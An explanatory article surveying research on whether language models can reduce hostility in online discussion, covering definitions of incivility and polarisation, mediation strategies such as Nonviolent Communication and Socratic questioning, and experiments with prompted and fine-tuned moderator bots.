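# Can language models be steered to reduce hostility in online discussion?

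## What counts as hostility, and where a model can step in

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tested whether these models can calm arguments on social media, in comment sections and in chat, for instance by answering an angry poster or suggesting gentler wording before someone posts. Steering a model means making it reply in a chosen manner, through written instructions or further training. Getting a model to reply politely is easier than finding out whether people then treat each other better. Whether they do depends a good deal on what one counts as hostility.

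### Rude, extreme, or both

Hostility here means insults, contempt, threats or personal attacks aimed at another participant in a discussion. Disagreement does not count, however strong it is. This invented comment is hostile, although its position is very moderate: "Only a moron would want bus fares up by more than 2%. Go back to school." A courteous comment can still argue for taking a basic right away from many people, as in this second invented example: "Thanks for explaining that. I still think people on welfare should not be allowed to vote, and I'm happy to say why."

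The view about welfare and voting is an example from Rossini's *Beyond Incivility*, which also offers a test for separating tone from substance. The test is to remove the swearing or name-calling from a comment. If the comment is then civil and still makes the same point, the problem was its tone, and Rossini calls it uncivil. If it still attacks a group's rights or standing, she calls it intolerant. Two coders applied her scheme to 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news, posted on Facebook and news sites, and marked 37.8% as uncivil and 7.8% as intolerant. Only 10.8% of the uncivil comments were also intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant comments were civil.

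Rossini's definition of incivility is broader than hostility, since it includes plain profanity and attacks on arguments as well as attacks on people. Some of the incivility was probably meant for politicians who would never read it, since the odds of incivility were about 39% lower when a commenter was replying to someone else in the discussion. But incivility was also associated with disagreement and with giving reasons for an opinion, so a filter that deleted every rude comment would delete a fair amount of argument too.

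In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) applied the same distinction to 2,030 memes from a collection that researchers use to test hate detectors. They labelled 13% uncivil but tolerant, 6% civil but intolerant, and 31% both. Roughly 70% of the uncivil memes were therefore also intolerant, a far higher share than in Rossini's sample, as one would expect from material gathered for its hatefulness. The overlap between incivility and intolerance varies by sample, but in both samples one appeared without the other often enough to need separate terms.

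Many of the experiments on calming people down use a toxicity score as a rough stand-in for hostility. The score is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely readers are to find a comment rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave the discussion.

### Two kinds of polarisation

People also confuse hostility with polarisation, which has two kinds. Ideological polarisation is the distance between the two sides' opinions on the issues, as when one party wants higher welfare payments and the other wants to create more jobs instead. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the people on the other side. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019), in *The origins and consequences of affective polarization in the United States*, describe Democrats and Republicans who call each other hypocritical, selfish and closed-minded and would rather not socialise with each other. Alam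 and Gill (2026), in *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, write that the two kinds are only moderately related, and that wide disagreement without animosity can be good for a democracy because it offers more solutions to consider.

Affective polarisation is a feeling about a group, whereas hostility is behaviour towards a person. *Estimating affective polarization on a social network* connects the two by measuring how steeply hostility rises as two people disagree more. By that measure, a forum where everyone is equally hostile to everyone has low affective polarisation.

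Survey evidence does not show a close link between political hostility and affective polarisation either. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026), in *Social media users experience more political hostility in less economically equal...*, questioned 15,202 people in 30 countries and, to their surprise, found no relationship between the two. Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen (2026), in *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users*, matched Americans' survey answers to their posts and found more hostility among the politically interested and knowledgeable. For some forms of engagement, especially political participation, the association was stronger among people with more polarised feelings about political leaders. Polarisation and hostility may therefore be connected, but only under some conditions. A tool that halved the number of insults could leave partisan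 dislike and opinions on the issues unchanged.

### How an argument gets worse

*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari et al., 2025) describes the usual course of a flame war, a long exchange in which disagreement turns into personal attack. Something triggers it, each side answers the other in kind, and both harden their positions. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton et al., 2026) offers a psychological explanation for why people answer in kind. An insult signals contempt, which pushes its target out of the group, and people who feel pushed out have less self-control and are more likely to retaliate.

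It does not take much to make someone hostile online. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) paid online workers to take a timed 15-question quiz and then comment on an article about the 2016 Democratic primary. Some got an easy quiz and others a very hard one, which put them in a worse mood. Participants then saw either three harmless comments or three troll posts at the top of the thread. The "troll" label covers swearing as well as personal attacks. The table gives the share of participants' own posts that were trolling.

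| | Harmless first comments | Troll posts first |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| Hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

The same researchers then studied more than 16 million posts on CNN.com and found that a quarter of those flagged for abuse came from users with no earlier record of it.

Hostility also depends on a person's character. In all 30 countries that Bor and colleagues surveyed, people who reported being hostile online also tended strongly to report being hostile face to face (standardised coefficient 0.77). These results fit together if hostile users are a mixture of habitual offenders and ordinary people having a bad day. Earlier research on Reddit, a large site made up of separately moderated forums called subreddits, suggests such a mixture. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over two-thirds of the accounts posting extremely toxic content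 do so only occasionally. A calm reply seems more likely to influence these occasional offenders than people who are also hostile face to face.

There is often time to step in before a discussion turns toxic. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) covers 198 toxic threads on GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code. Annotators judged that 34 of the threads turned toxic without warning. In 159 they found at least one earlier uncivil remark where the conversation had begun to deteriorate, and in 88 of those they found several. They could not agree on the other five. Because every thread in the set turned toxic, the figures don't show how often an uncivil remark passes without consequence, and a model that stepped in at each one might interrupt many conversations that would have been fine.

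### Deleting the comment or answering it

Platforms mostly deal with hostility by removing comments and suspending or banning the people who write them. This spares later readers, and the experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that fewer hostile posts at the top of a thread should also mean fewer below.

Removing a hostile comment doesn't resolve the dispute. The person who wrote it still thinks the opponent is a fool, may now resent the moderators as well, and has no better idea of how to put the point. The opponent has already read the insult. Li and colleagues' main complaint about moderation is that it can suppress hostile speech while leaving the causes in place, so the hostility comes back. Foote and colleagues cite evidence that bans also risk driving people into more extreme communities. Hemphill and colleagues go further and take the persistence of toxic behaviour as a sign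 that current methods may not work. That argument is weaker, because nobody knows what the same sites would look like without removals.

The alternative is to talk to the people involved. *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (Cho, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this conversational moderation. Human moderators can do it, but they report that it is hard to learn and mentally draining, and few volunteers want to reason with someone who has just abused a stranger. A program does not get tired or take offence, and it can work in thousands of threads at once. That makes it worth trying, though people may not listen to it.

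### Four places for a model

A model can join the debate as an opponent, arguing the other side without insults so that the person meets disagreement but no provocation. The nearest evidence comes from research on persuasion. Foote and colleagues list experiments in which short conversations with chatbots shifted people's policy views, preferences between candidates and belief in conspiracy theories. They also point out that nearly all the participants were paid, and that the changes were in what people said they believed. Such changes need not make people less hostile when they discuss these subjects.

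A mediator is a third party who addresses the people in a dispute without taking a side. In Li and colleagues' approach, the model first reads the whole thread for unfair claims, emotional triggers and points of escalation, then writes a message that acknowledges the participants' concerns and directs them back to their actual disagreement.

A rewriting assistant privately suggests calmer wording to the writer before a message is sent. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, built one for online chats between Americans who disagreed about gun regulation. At intervals, it offered one of the two people three rewordings of their message that kept the point but restated the other side's view, acknowledged that view as legitimate, or were more polite. The writer could send one of them, edit it, or keep the original.

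The private chatbot is used after a hostile comment has been posted. Foote and colleagues invited Reddit users to talk with a bot by direct message after moderators removed one of their comments for toxicity.

These positions differ in who is watching. A mediator in a public thread corrects people in front of an audience, which may shame them or make them more stubborn. The private chatbot has no audience, and the rewriting assistant never addresses the other party. Some systems fall between these positions. The bot that Hemphill and colleagues ran on Reddit replied in public, like a mediator, but only to the person who had posted an insult. It picked each reply at random from 35 that the researchers had written, rather than generating it with a language model.

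### Prompts and fine-tuning

Whatever its position, a model must be told how to behave. A prompt is the text the model receives before it writes, such as a user's question or a pasted thread with the request "write a reply that calms this down". A system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the conversation begins, usually where the user cannot see them. Foote and colleagues wrote different instructions for each version of their bot. One version had to tell stories, while another had to appeal to community norms and received the subreddit's rules as part of its prompt. Every version also received the text of the removed comment.

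A prompt can include a few worked examples, such as three rude messages each paired with a polite version, and the model will usually follow the same pattern. Prompting doesn't alter the model, so the behaviour stops when the prompt is removed.

Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model itself. Further training, on examples or on a reward signal (a score for each reply), adjusts the internal numbers that determine what the model writes, so the new manner persists without any instructions. Cho and colleagues tested both kinds of system as moderators. The fine-tuned system was Cosmo-XL, a dialogue model whose training material included conversations built around social rules of thumb. The prompted systems were versions of GPT-4 that differed only in their prompts. Anyone who can write a paragraph can write a prompt and revise it the same afternoon. Fine-tuning requires data, computing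 power and access to the model's internals or to a service that offers the training.

### Whose calm?

A claim that a model reduced hostility can mean three different things: the model's own reply was calmer, the person's next message was calmer, or the person behaved better later, with other people and without the model present. Each result is worth having, but achieving one doesn't guarantee the next.

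In a study by Cho and colleagues, participants played a user in need of moderation and then rated the bot. They found the prompted models' feedback specific and fair, but the models had much more trouble making them more respectful or cooperative. Part of the reason may be that people can find a machine's courtesy irritating. Several of the Reddit users who talked to the bots built by Foote and colleagues found them condescending, and one asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?"

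In the same Reddit experiment, the bots never answered in anger, even when users cursed at them or tried to trick them. Partway through, the researchers made the bots more casual and steered the conversation away from the removed comment. Hostile conversations then fell from 29% to 11%, and conversations in which the person reflected on their own behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. The invitation also changed, and a smaller share of people accepted it, so the changes to the bots may not explain all of the improvement. Yet no version of the bot produced a statistically significant change in toxic behaviour over the following month, compared with a control group. With 893 people split among two control groups and five kinds of bot, the experiment could have missed a small effect. People with a more hostile history, who had the most to change, were also less likely to have a good conversation.

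Users' later conduct can still improve. Hemphill and colleagues randomly assigned Reddit users who had posted an insult to receive either a public reply from a bot or no reply, then tracked how often they insulted anyone afterwards. Some kinds of reply lowered the rate, and expressions of appreciation lowered it most. This measure does not depend on how users answered the bot, so someone could respond angrily and still post fewer insults the next week.

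When an assistant suggests rewrites, the model's tone is hard to separate from the person's, because any suggestion the person accepts becomes their next message. Participants in the gun-regulation chats accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, so the tone of their messages improved almost by construction. Better evidence of any change in hostility comes from the other person's replies and from what the writer sends once the assistant is switched off.

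## Choosing a conflict-resolution strategy

An instruction to "reply calmly" does not specify a strategy for resolving conflict. A model could calmly scold two people who are insulting each other, sympathise with them, propose a deal or change the subject, and there is no reason to expect these replies to have the same effect. Designers have mostly borrowed their strategies from management research, negotiation and therapy.

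The strategies are easier to compare on one example. Suppose a town plans to replace the parking on a shopping street with a cycle lane. Ana, who owns a bakery there, writes in a local group: "The bike crowd won't be happy until every shop on this street is boarded up. Selfish idiots." Ben, who cycles to work, answers: "A van nearly killed me outside your shop last month. But sure, cry about your parking, you heartless moron." Both comments are hostile, but they also express real worries about shops closing and cyclists getting hurt.

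### Five modes of handling conflict

The Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument is a questionnaire that Kenneth Thomas and Ralph Kilmann published in 1974, mainly for use in workplaces. From each of 30 pairs of statements, people choose the one that better describes how they act when their wishes clash with someone else's. Their answers measure their assertiveness, which is how hard they push their own concerns, and their cooperativeness, which is how far they try to satisfy the other person's. These two scales define five modes of handling conflict. The replies in the table are invented examples of how a model might use each mode.

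| Mode | Assertiveness | Cooperativeness | Reply to Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | High | Low | "Safety matters more than parking. The lane should go ahead." |
| Collaborating | High | High | "Ana needs customers who can stop nearby and Ben needs a road he can survive. Would a lane on one side and short-stay bays on the other give you both?" |
| Compromising | Medium | Medium | "Could you each give something up? Half the parking goes, and the lane covers only the worst stretch." |
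| Avoiding | Low | Low | "This has got heated. Maybe leave it until the council publishes its traffic count." |
| Accommodating | Low | High | "Ana, losing the parking could really hurt a small bakery. Ben, anyone would be shaken after a near miss like that." |

Compromising and collaborating are easy to confuse. Compromising means splitting the difference between two stated positions, while collaborating means looking for an arrangement that meets the concerns behind them. To collaborate, the model needs to have or get information about those concerns.

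Thomas and Kilmann did not rank the modes. Competing can be right in an emergency, and avoiding is often sensible when the quarrel is trivial or the two people will never meet again, as is the case in many online quarrels.

These modes fit a mediator awkwardly because the scheme describes the parties to a dispute, and a mediator isn't one. Unlike Ana, who has a bakery to protect, the model has no concerns of its own to assert. A designer therefore has to decide what assertiveness means for a third party. In the table, it means pressing for a particular outcome. By that definition, the competing reply takes Ben's side, so a model that used it would no longer be mediating.

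### Needs, interests and questions

Nonviolent Communication, a method that the American psychologist Marshall Rosenberg developed from the 1960s onwards, is based on the idea that blame and insults are clumsy expressions of unmet needs. If Ana calls people "selfish idiots", they will defend themselves, but they have much less to defend against if she says she is afraid of losing her bakery.

The method has four steps. The speaker describes what happened without judging it (the observation), names the emotion it caused (the feeling), says what they need, and makes a specific request that the other person is free to refuse. Ana could do this for herself, but a mediator has to guess the feeling and the need, so it usually asks about them: "Ana, the plan removes the parking outside your bakery. Are you worried because you need customers to be able to reach you? Ben, a van nearly hit you there.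 Are you frightened because you need to get to work safely? Would each of you be willing to say what you think the other is worried about?"

That is a lot of text for a comment thread, and it sounds like a counsellor. Some Reddit users in the experiment by Foote and colleagues already found the bots condescending. A program that tells strangers how they feel may well annoy them more, especially when it guesses wrong.

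*The Strategic Use of Interests, Rights, and Power to Resolve Disputes* (Anne Lytle, Jeanne Brett and Debra Shapiro, 1999) sorts what people say in disputes into three kinds of argument, building on earlier work by Brett, William Ury and Stephen Goldberg. An argument from interests concerns what each side needs and why. An argument from rights appeals to a standard such as a law, a contract or a rule, and an argument from power threatens to make the other side worse off. Arguments from rights and power usually produce a loser, and they tend to draw a reply of the same kind, such as a counter-threat. The paper therefore advises negotiators to steer back to interests instead of replying in kind, if necessary by attaching a proposal about interests to a statement about rights.

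A power-based reply to Ana and Ben would be "One more insult and I'm locking this thread," and a rights-based reply would be "The group's rules ban personal attacks." A mediator following the advice might write: "The group's rules ban personal attacks, so please drop those. Ana, when do most of your customers need to park? Ben, which part of the street feels dangerous?"

In these terms, removing a comment because it breaks a rule combines rights with power. A bot that cannot lock a thread or remove anyone has no power to invoke, and users will soon notice.

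Socratic questioning comes from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that helps people examine the beliefs behind their distress. The therapist asks questions that the patient can answer and that bear on whether a belief is true, rather than contradicting it. In the version the psychologist Christine Padesky described in the 1990s, the therapist asks for information, listens, summarises what the patient has said, and finally asks how it fits with the original belief. The reasoning is that people trust conclusions they reach themselves more than conclusions they are given.

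A Socratic mediator might ask, "Ana, has anyone in this group said they want the shops to close? Do any of your customers come by bike? Ben, what would you worry about if you had a shop on that street?" Those questions cover only the first of Padesky's steps. The last step depends on the answers, so the method suits a private chat better than a single comment in a public thread. It also suits people who have asked for help, as a therapist's patient has. Ana came to complain about a cycle lane and may feel cross-examined. Cho and colleagues built moderators on both Nonviolent Communication and Socratic questioning.

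### Receptive wording, norms and stories

Conversational receptiveness is wording that shows willingness to engage with an opposing view. Michael Yeomans, Julia Minson and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2020, trained an algorithm to find which features of a message make readers see its author as receptive. Based on the results, they recommend hedging claims, emphasising points of agreement, acknowledging what the other person has said, and phrasing things positively.

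The recipe is for people who have a view and want to keep it, so it suits a model that argues the other side, or a rewriting assistant, better than a mediator. An assistant could offer Ben this version of his message, which keeps his support for the lane and his mention of the van: "I understand that losing the parking could cost you customers, and I'd hate to see the bakery go. But a van nearly hit me outside your shop last month, so I think the street probably needs a protected lane."

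Yeomans and colleagues also found that Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. This is encouraging because it measures how other people behaved, although receptive editors may differ from their colleagues in other ways. In *Mitigating perceived polarization by acknowledging subjectivity*, 175 participants read news discussions with and without phrases such as "I think", which are a small part of the recipe, and saw the discussions with these phrases as less polarised. In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024), Kambhatla and colleagues had a language model add hedges, acknowledgements and points of agreement to people's comments on controversial topics, and American readers judged the new versions more receptive than the originals. Hruschka and Appel (2026) have since used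 receptive wording in chatbots that talk with people about politics.

An appeal to norms tells people what most members of their group do (a descriptive norm) or what members think one ought to do (an injunctive norm). A mediator could use both by saying, "Most people here manage to disagree about the lane without insults, and the group expects it." This approach relies on people taking their cue from those around them, and the experiment in which troll posts at the top of a thread led to more trolling below suggests that they do. But the appeal works only if people believe it. In a thread that already has forty insults, everyone can see that "most people here are polite" is false. An appeal to norms also doesn't give Ana and Ben anything to say about the lane.

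Stories are supposed to work because listeners follow someone's experience instead of preparing a rebuttal. A model might tell Ana and Ben, "A florist in the next town fought a lane like this because she was sure it would ruin her. Then her son started cycling to school, and she worried about both her shop and his safety." A language model has no acquaintances to tell stories about, so it must either retell a true story or invent one, and presenting an invented story as true would be a lie.

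Clearly labelled fiction may be enough to improve attitudes towards political opponents. *Can Generative AI Promote Democracy?* reports on 321 college students, some of whom listened to five AI-generated stories about civic life. Listening was associated with warmer attitudes towards people on the other political side, and this seemed to happen because students identified emotionally with characters from that side. Making the language more vivid and emotive did not help. The students were listening quietly, though, so the effect may not carry over to people who have just been insulted in an online discussion.

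*Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (2019) paired Hebrew speakers with Arabic speakers, and either an expert or a program helped each pair create a story together. After the sessions, participants were less angry towards the other side and more willing to learn about it, but no more willing to compromise. Anger fell mostly among the Hebrew speakers, while willingness to learn rose mostly among the Arabic speakers. The program did about as well as the expert, and 36 of the 48 people who worked with it thought it was a person. These results are good if the aim is to reduce hostility, but would count as a failure if the aim were agreement.

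### What readers thought of mediators in finished debates

In *AI-Driven Mediation Strategies for Audience Depolarisation in Online Debates*, Govers, Velloso and colleagues (2024) tested the Thomas-Kilmann modes on an audience. They had language models write mediator comments in the style of different modes, then showed American participants polarised online threads that included comments by models and by human mediators. A comparison condition had no mediator.

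The researchers studied the readers rather than the people arguing. They measured whether a reader's opinion on the topic became less polarised, how strong the reader found the mediator's argument, and how realistic the reader thought it was that the debaters would ever agree. They called the last measure the Perceived Consensus Score.

Accommodating comments were the most effective at depolarising opinions. Readers who saw one were about three times as likely to depolarise as readers who saw no mediator. Compromising and the forceful mode, which corresponds to competing, both did poorly on this measure. The more cooperative modes also scored higher for argument strength.

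Readers who saw a compromising comment, however, were 22.2% more likely than those without a mediator to believe that the debaters could reach a consensus. *From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025) summarises the study as showing that highly cooperative modes also raised expectations of consensus, so compromising was probably not the only strategy that did.

One possible explanation for the split is that a proposal to keep half the parking shows onlookers that Ana and Ben could reach a deal, but gives an onlooker who hates cycle lanes no reason to hate them less. A comment that takes the onlooker's worry seriously might give them one. This is a guess, and other explanations would fit the same numbers.

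Both results are ratios, which can make small effects sound large. "Three times as likely" could mean that the number of readers who moderated their opinions rose from 5 in 100 without a mediator to 15 with one, or from 20 to 60.

A larger difficulty is that "depolarise" here refers to ideological polarisation, which concerns the reader's opinion on the issue. Govers and colleagues did not measure whether anyone became less hostile. A mediator that shifts readers' opinions is also doing more than managing conflict, and some readers would object to that.

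The design could not have shown a drop in hostility among the debaters, because the debates were already over and no debater responded to the mediator. Readers who rated the chance of consensus were predicting how strangers would react. A debater might find the accommodating comment patronising, or take it as permission to carry on, and the readers' ratings would not record either reaction.

Some evidence suggests that observers judge moderators differently from the people being moderated. Cho and colleagues had participants play the part of a moderated user, then asked four other people to rate each finished conversation. The observers' ratings of the GPT-based moderators were similar to the participants' for being fair and specific, but significantly lower for making the user more cooperative and respectful. Cho and colleagues conclude that a moderator can influence someone more than the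 person's messages reveal. It is equally possible that the participants overrated their own improvement. In either case, observers' ratings are a poor substitute for asking the people in the argument, and watching what those people do next would be better still.

The audience still matters. A public thread usually has many more readers than writers, and a comment that leaves Ana and Ben as angry as before could keep a dozen others from joining in. Govers and colleagues set out to study readers and learned something about them, so their results mislead only when someone cites them as proof that accommodating bots calm the people arguing.

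### Later comparisons

*AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a research project with two pre-registered studies, compares ten kinds of intervention. In its completed study, participants read heated conversations written by a language model, each followed by a message from a facilitator. They rated the facilitator on fairness, effectiveness, trust and similar qualities. They preferred emotional validation, bridging the two positions, and perspective-taking, which means asking people to see the matter from the other side. Appeals to norms, either what other people do or what the community expects, came last.

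Validation resembles the accommodating mode, so the two studies' findings agree, but participants in both were spectators. The Reddit experiment by Hemphill and colleagues provides more convincing support because it tested replies to people who had actually posted an insult. Expressions of appreciation did most to reduce their later insults. Three rather different studies therefore support replies that give people some recognition before asking anything of them, although only the Reddit experiment measured hostile behaviour.

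The evidence against reminding people of norms is less conclusive. People dislike being told off, and they may dislike watching it happen to others, but a reminder can work even on someone who resents it. The project's second study, still under way, has a model intervene in live conversations between people who really disagree, so it should show whether the unpopular strategies are also ineffective.

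*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) used the Thomas-Kilmann modes for their original purpose, to describe the disputants. Language models played all the roles, and the researchers varied how the disputants behaved. Collaborating disputants had the highest success rate, 93%, and were the most satisfied. When both sides were aggressive, the conflict was more likely to escalate and break down. The high success rate is partly built in, because a model told to collaborate will do so. Still, the simulation is a reminder that a mediator's strategy is only one influence on the outcome, and that the same words may work for one pair of people but not another.

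In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), participants can reply to the mediator. They play a buyer and a seller in a dispute that ended in deadlock about one time in five when it was used earlier without a mediator. The mediator is either a novice human or a language model, and both work from the same written instructions and can look up what each side cares about most. This allows a kind of collaborating in which each side gives way on whatever matters least to it, which is hard to manage in a comment section. If Ana cares only about the morning trade and Ben only about the evening rush, they could make a deal, but a mediator in their thread would first have to get them to say what they care about.

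### Changing strategy, and staying quiet

A designer can let the model choose a strategy during the discussion. In the system that Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles built, people give their opinions on a question and a model drafts a proposal meant to suit everyone. If someone rejects it, the model asks why and then chooses among five strategies for the next draft: clarifying a misunderstanding, summarising the discussion, highlighting common ground, proposing a compromise, or rephrasing the question. The cycle repeats until everyone accepts or the discussion ends.

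The researchers used the system to compare three models, and ChatGPT 4.0 needed the fewest rounds. They did not compare the strategies with one another. The topics were fairly mild, such as climate action and access to clean water, and the list reflects this in having no strategy for a furious participant. Someone who rejects a proposal because the last commenter called him an idiot needs something other than a clearer definition. For hostile threads, a designer would have to add at least one strategy that deals with the insult.

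*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* takes a different approach to the same problem.

One of the facilitators in this 2026 study of groups dividing money between charities uses a list of conversation problems, each with a matching response. The list includes drifting off topic, low engagement and premature consensus, where a group agrees before thinking the matter through. A model that pushes for harmony could cause premature consensus even in a flame war. If Ana stops objecting because the bot has made objecting feel rude, the thread will be calmer, but the town will know less about what its shopkeepers think.

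Choosing a strategy also means choosing whether the model should intervene. In the live study for *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, the facilitator responds to signs of frustration or dismissiveness, one-sided claims, two people restating their views without engaging with each other, or any rebuttal. It then has to wait for at least eight messages from participants before it can post again, and it has a limit for the whole session. These limits are sensible, but rebuttal is a doubtful trigger if the aim is to reduce hostility, because healthy arguments consist of rebuttals.

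Models do not yet seem good at this decision. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) compared language models with ten experts, who were asked whether they would step in as facilitators in 1,224 passages from discussions. The models differed from the experts mainly in how often they thought a discussion needed help, and they were highly inconsistent about when to step in. Encoder-only models, which are language models that classify text instead of writing it, were more reliable. A designer might therefore let a classifier decide when to interrupt Ana and Ben, and use a generative model only to write the reply.

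## Steering by prompt

A designer who wants to use Nonviolent Communication with Ana and Ben could just name it in the system prompt: "You are a mediator who uses Nonviolent Communication." Large models can explain the method's four steps when asked, but they may not follow them in the middle of an argument. Two research teams have built prompts on this method. One only named it, while the other translated it into rules.

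### From a method to rules

The rules come from *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026). The paper's chatbot talks privately with one person about a conflict with someone else, so it acts as an adviser rather than a mediator. The table paraphrases the seven rules and gives an invented reply that would break each one. In these examples, Ana has told the chatbot about her quarrel with Ben.

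| Rule | A reply to Ana that would break it |
|---|---|
| Describe what happened in observable facts. Don't guess at motives or assume bad faith. | "Ben only brought up the van to win the argument." |
| Acknowledge the user's feelings without joining in the blame. | "Anyone would be furious with someone that selfish." |
| Don't sort people into right and wrong. Talk about effects, needs and choices. | "Ben is in the wrong here." |
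| Never encourage humiliation or public shaming. | "Post a screenshot so his boss can see what he called you." |
| Don't push confrontation by default. Consider timing, readiness, consent and power, and offer alternatives. | "Go and have it out with him tonight." |
| Offer options and leave the choice to the user. | "You have to leave that group." |
| Ask before advising if important details are missing. | "Here are five ways to save your bakery." |

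The prompt also includes an instruction to use a calm, respectful tone, and it ends with a statement that the model's role is to help the user think clearly, not to judge who is right.

The first and last rules matter most. A model that has only Ana's account cannot know why Ben wrote what he did. If it guesses that his motive was bad, it gives her a new grievance, which she may well take back to the thread. Early advice can also rest on a wrong guess. Ana might be worried about deliveries rather than customers, and if the model made five suggestions for the wrong problem, she would conclude that nobody was listening.

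Sun and colleagues call these rules process-level guidance. They limit what the model may do with a message and leave the wording open. The prompt doesn't require the model to name an emotion, use a validating phrase or follow a fixed order. If it had dictated "I hear that you're feeling frustrated", every user would have received that sentence, some of them several times in one conversation. The model can follow a ban on guessing at motives in many ways, and the ban applies to a family argument as well as to a dispute about a cycle lane.

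Such rules are hard to check, though. A program can check whether a reply contains a required phrase, but deciding whether "important details" were missing takes judgment. Sun and colleagues wrote a checklist for a model judge, covering five failures such as endorsing humiliation or introducing retaliatory language that the user hadn't used. However, they tabulate only what happened to the user's mood, not how often the model followed the rules.

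### Five turns with a simulated user

To test the prompt, Sun and colleagues had language models play people with a grievance. They used 500 scenarios drawn from everyday conflicts at work, at home and in the neighbourhood, and ran each for five turns. Three fairly small models played the assistant, once with a standard system prompt and once with the rules. A model judge, DeepSeek-V3, read each conversation and scored how the user had changed. A score of -2 meant new hostility or a refusal to talk, 0 meant repeating the same complaints, and +2 meant the user had calmed down or begun to work on the problem. The table gives average scores, rounded to two decimal places, first with the standard prompt and then the rules.

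| Assistant | Low-resistance user | Medium-resistance user | High-resistance user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 1.02 → 1.11 | 0.50 → 0.66 | -0.53 → -0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 1.05 → 1.23 | 0.20 → 0.39 | -0.69 → -0.48 |
| Mistral (7B) | 1.19 → 1.35 | 0.75 → 0.86 | -1.15 → -0.93 |

All nine averages rose with the rules. For Llama-3.1 with the most resistant user, the average rose from -0.526 to -0.346, a gain of 0.18 on a scale that spans four points, but the average conversation still ended worse than it began. The number of conversations that escalated fell from 322 of 500 (64.4%) to 282 (56.4%). Of the other outcomes, 29 more conversations ended in stalemate, with the user going in circles, and only 11 more ended with the user calmer.

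The effect is small, though probably not due to chance within the simulation. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, counted more escalations overall but found a similar drop in the same pairing, from 75.6% to 66.6%. It also scored the rules higher in all nine pairings.

The three "resistance" levels are three different models playing the user. Sun and colleagues noticed that larger models in this role held more firmly to the original complaint, so they used a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) as the low-resistance user, one with 4 billion as the medium and one with 8 billion as the high. The labels therefore describe how these models behaved rather than types of people, and how well any simulated user represents a person is a separate question. Replacing the low-resistance user with the high-resistance one lowered Llama's score under the standard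 prompt by 1.55, more than eight times the gain from adding the rules. The high-resistance user was also Llama-3.1, so in the pairing above the same model was on both sides of the conversation.

The design also does not show why the rules worked. It compared the whole set with a standard prompt, so a single line such as "stay calm and ask questions first" might have worked as well. Repeating the test with one rule removed at a time would show which rules matter.

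### Letting the model play both sides

Cho and colleagues used simulated users earlier in the process, while writing their prompts. In their self-talk method, one model plays both the moderator and the person being moderated. They started from a real Reddit argument and had the two roles continue it for three turns each. The user's prompt described a rude and extreme Reddit user who gave curt replies and would not change their mind. They kept that prompt fixed, but read the conversations, revised the moderator's prompt and ran it again until the moderator's replies consistently showed the behaviour its prompt described.

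The method is inexpensive and exposes nobody to abuse. It mainly tests whether the model follows instructions, since a simulated user told not to change its mind can't show whether the moderator would change anyone's. It probably also works best in short conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model talking to itself drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds. A designer who let the two roles talk for much longer might correct habits that appear only when a model talks to itself.

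Cho and colleagues wrote three prompts for GPT-4. The plain prompt described a moderator who seeks a more civil online environment. The Nonviolent Communication prompt added little more than the method's name and attributed the method to "a wise and loving being". The Socratic prompt was much longer. Under it, the model was to acknowledge any frustration, put counterarguments to each participant, and then suggest specific ways for each to make their point better. It was also to keep its replies short, casual and unrepetitive, and to write as a real human Reddit user, not a bot. Users who later discover that the moderator is a bot are unlikely to trust it.

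The test used 20 Reddit threads on news, technology and science, each with a comment that Reddit had marked as controversial. Twenty-eight paid workers played the people who had written those comments. In each conversation, a worker exchanged three turns with a moderator, having been told it might be a person or a bot. The worker then answered four questions on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). Two were about how specific and how fair the moderator's feedback was, and two were about how much more cooperative and respectful the moderator had made the worker. Each moderator received 36 to 40 ratings.

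| Moderator | Specific | Fair | More cooperative | More respectful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmo-XL | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Cosmo-XL with Canary | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 2.58 | 2.86 | 2.36 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4, Nonviolent Communication | 2.34 | 2.79 | 2.13 | 1.66 |
| GPT-4, Socratic | 3.24 | 3.30 | 2.62 | 2.46 |

The Socratic prompt scored highest on all four questions, but its lead over every rival was statistically significant only for specificity and fairness, which are qualities of the model's own messages. On the questions about the participant's behaviour, even the best moderator scored between "so-so" and "somewhat". The observers' lower ratings for it were 1.89 for cooperation and 1.78 for respect.

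The more participants liked the character they were playing, the more cooperative and respectful they said they had become (a correlation of 0.37 for each). Cho and colleagues had expected the opposite, that participants who liked their character would be more stubborn on its behalf. People may be reluctant to make a character they like behave rudely.

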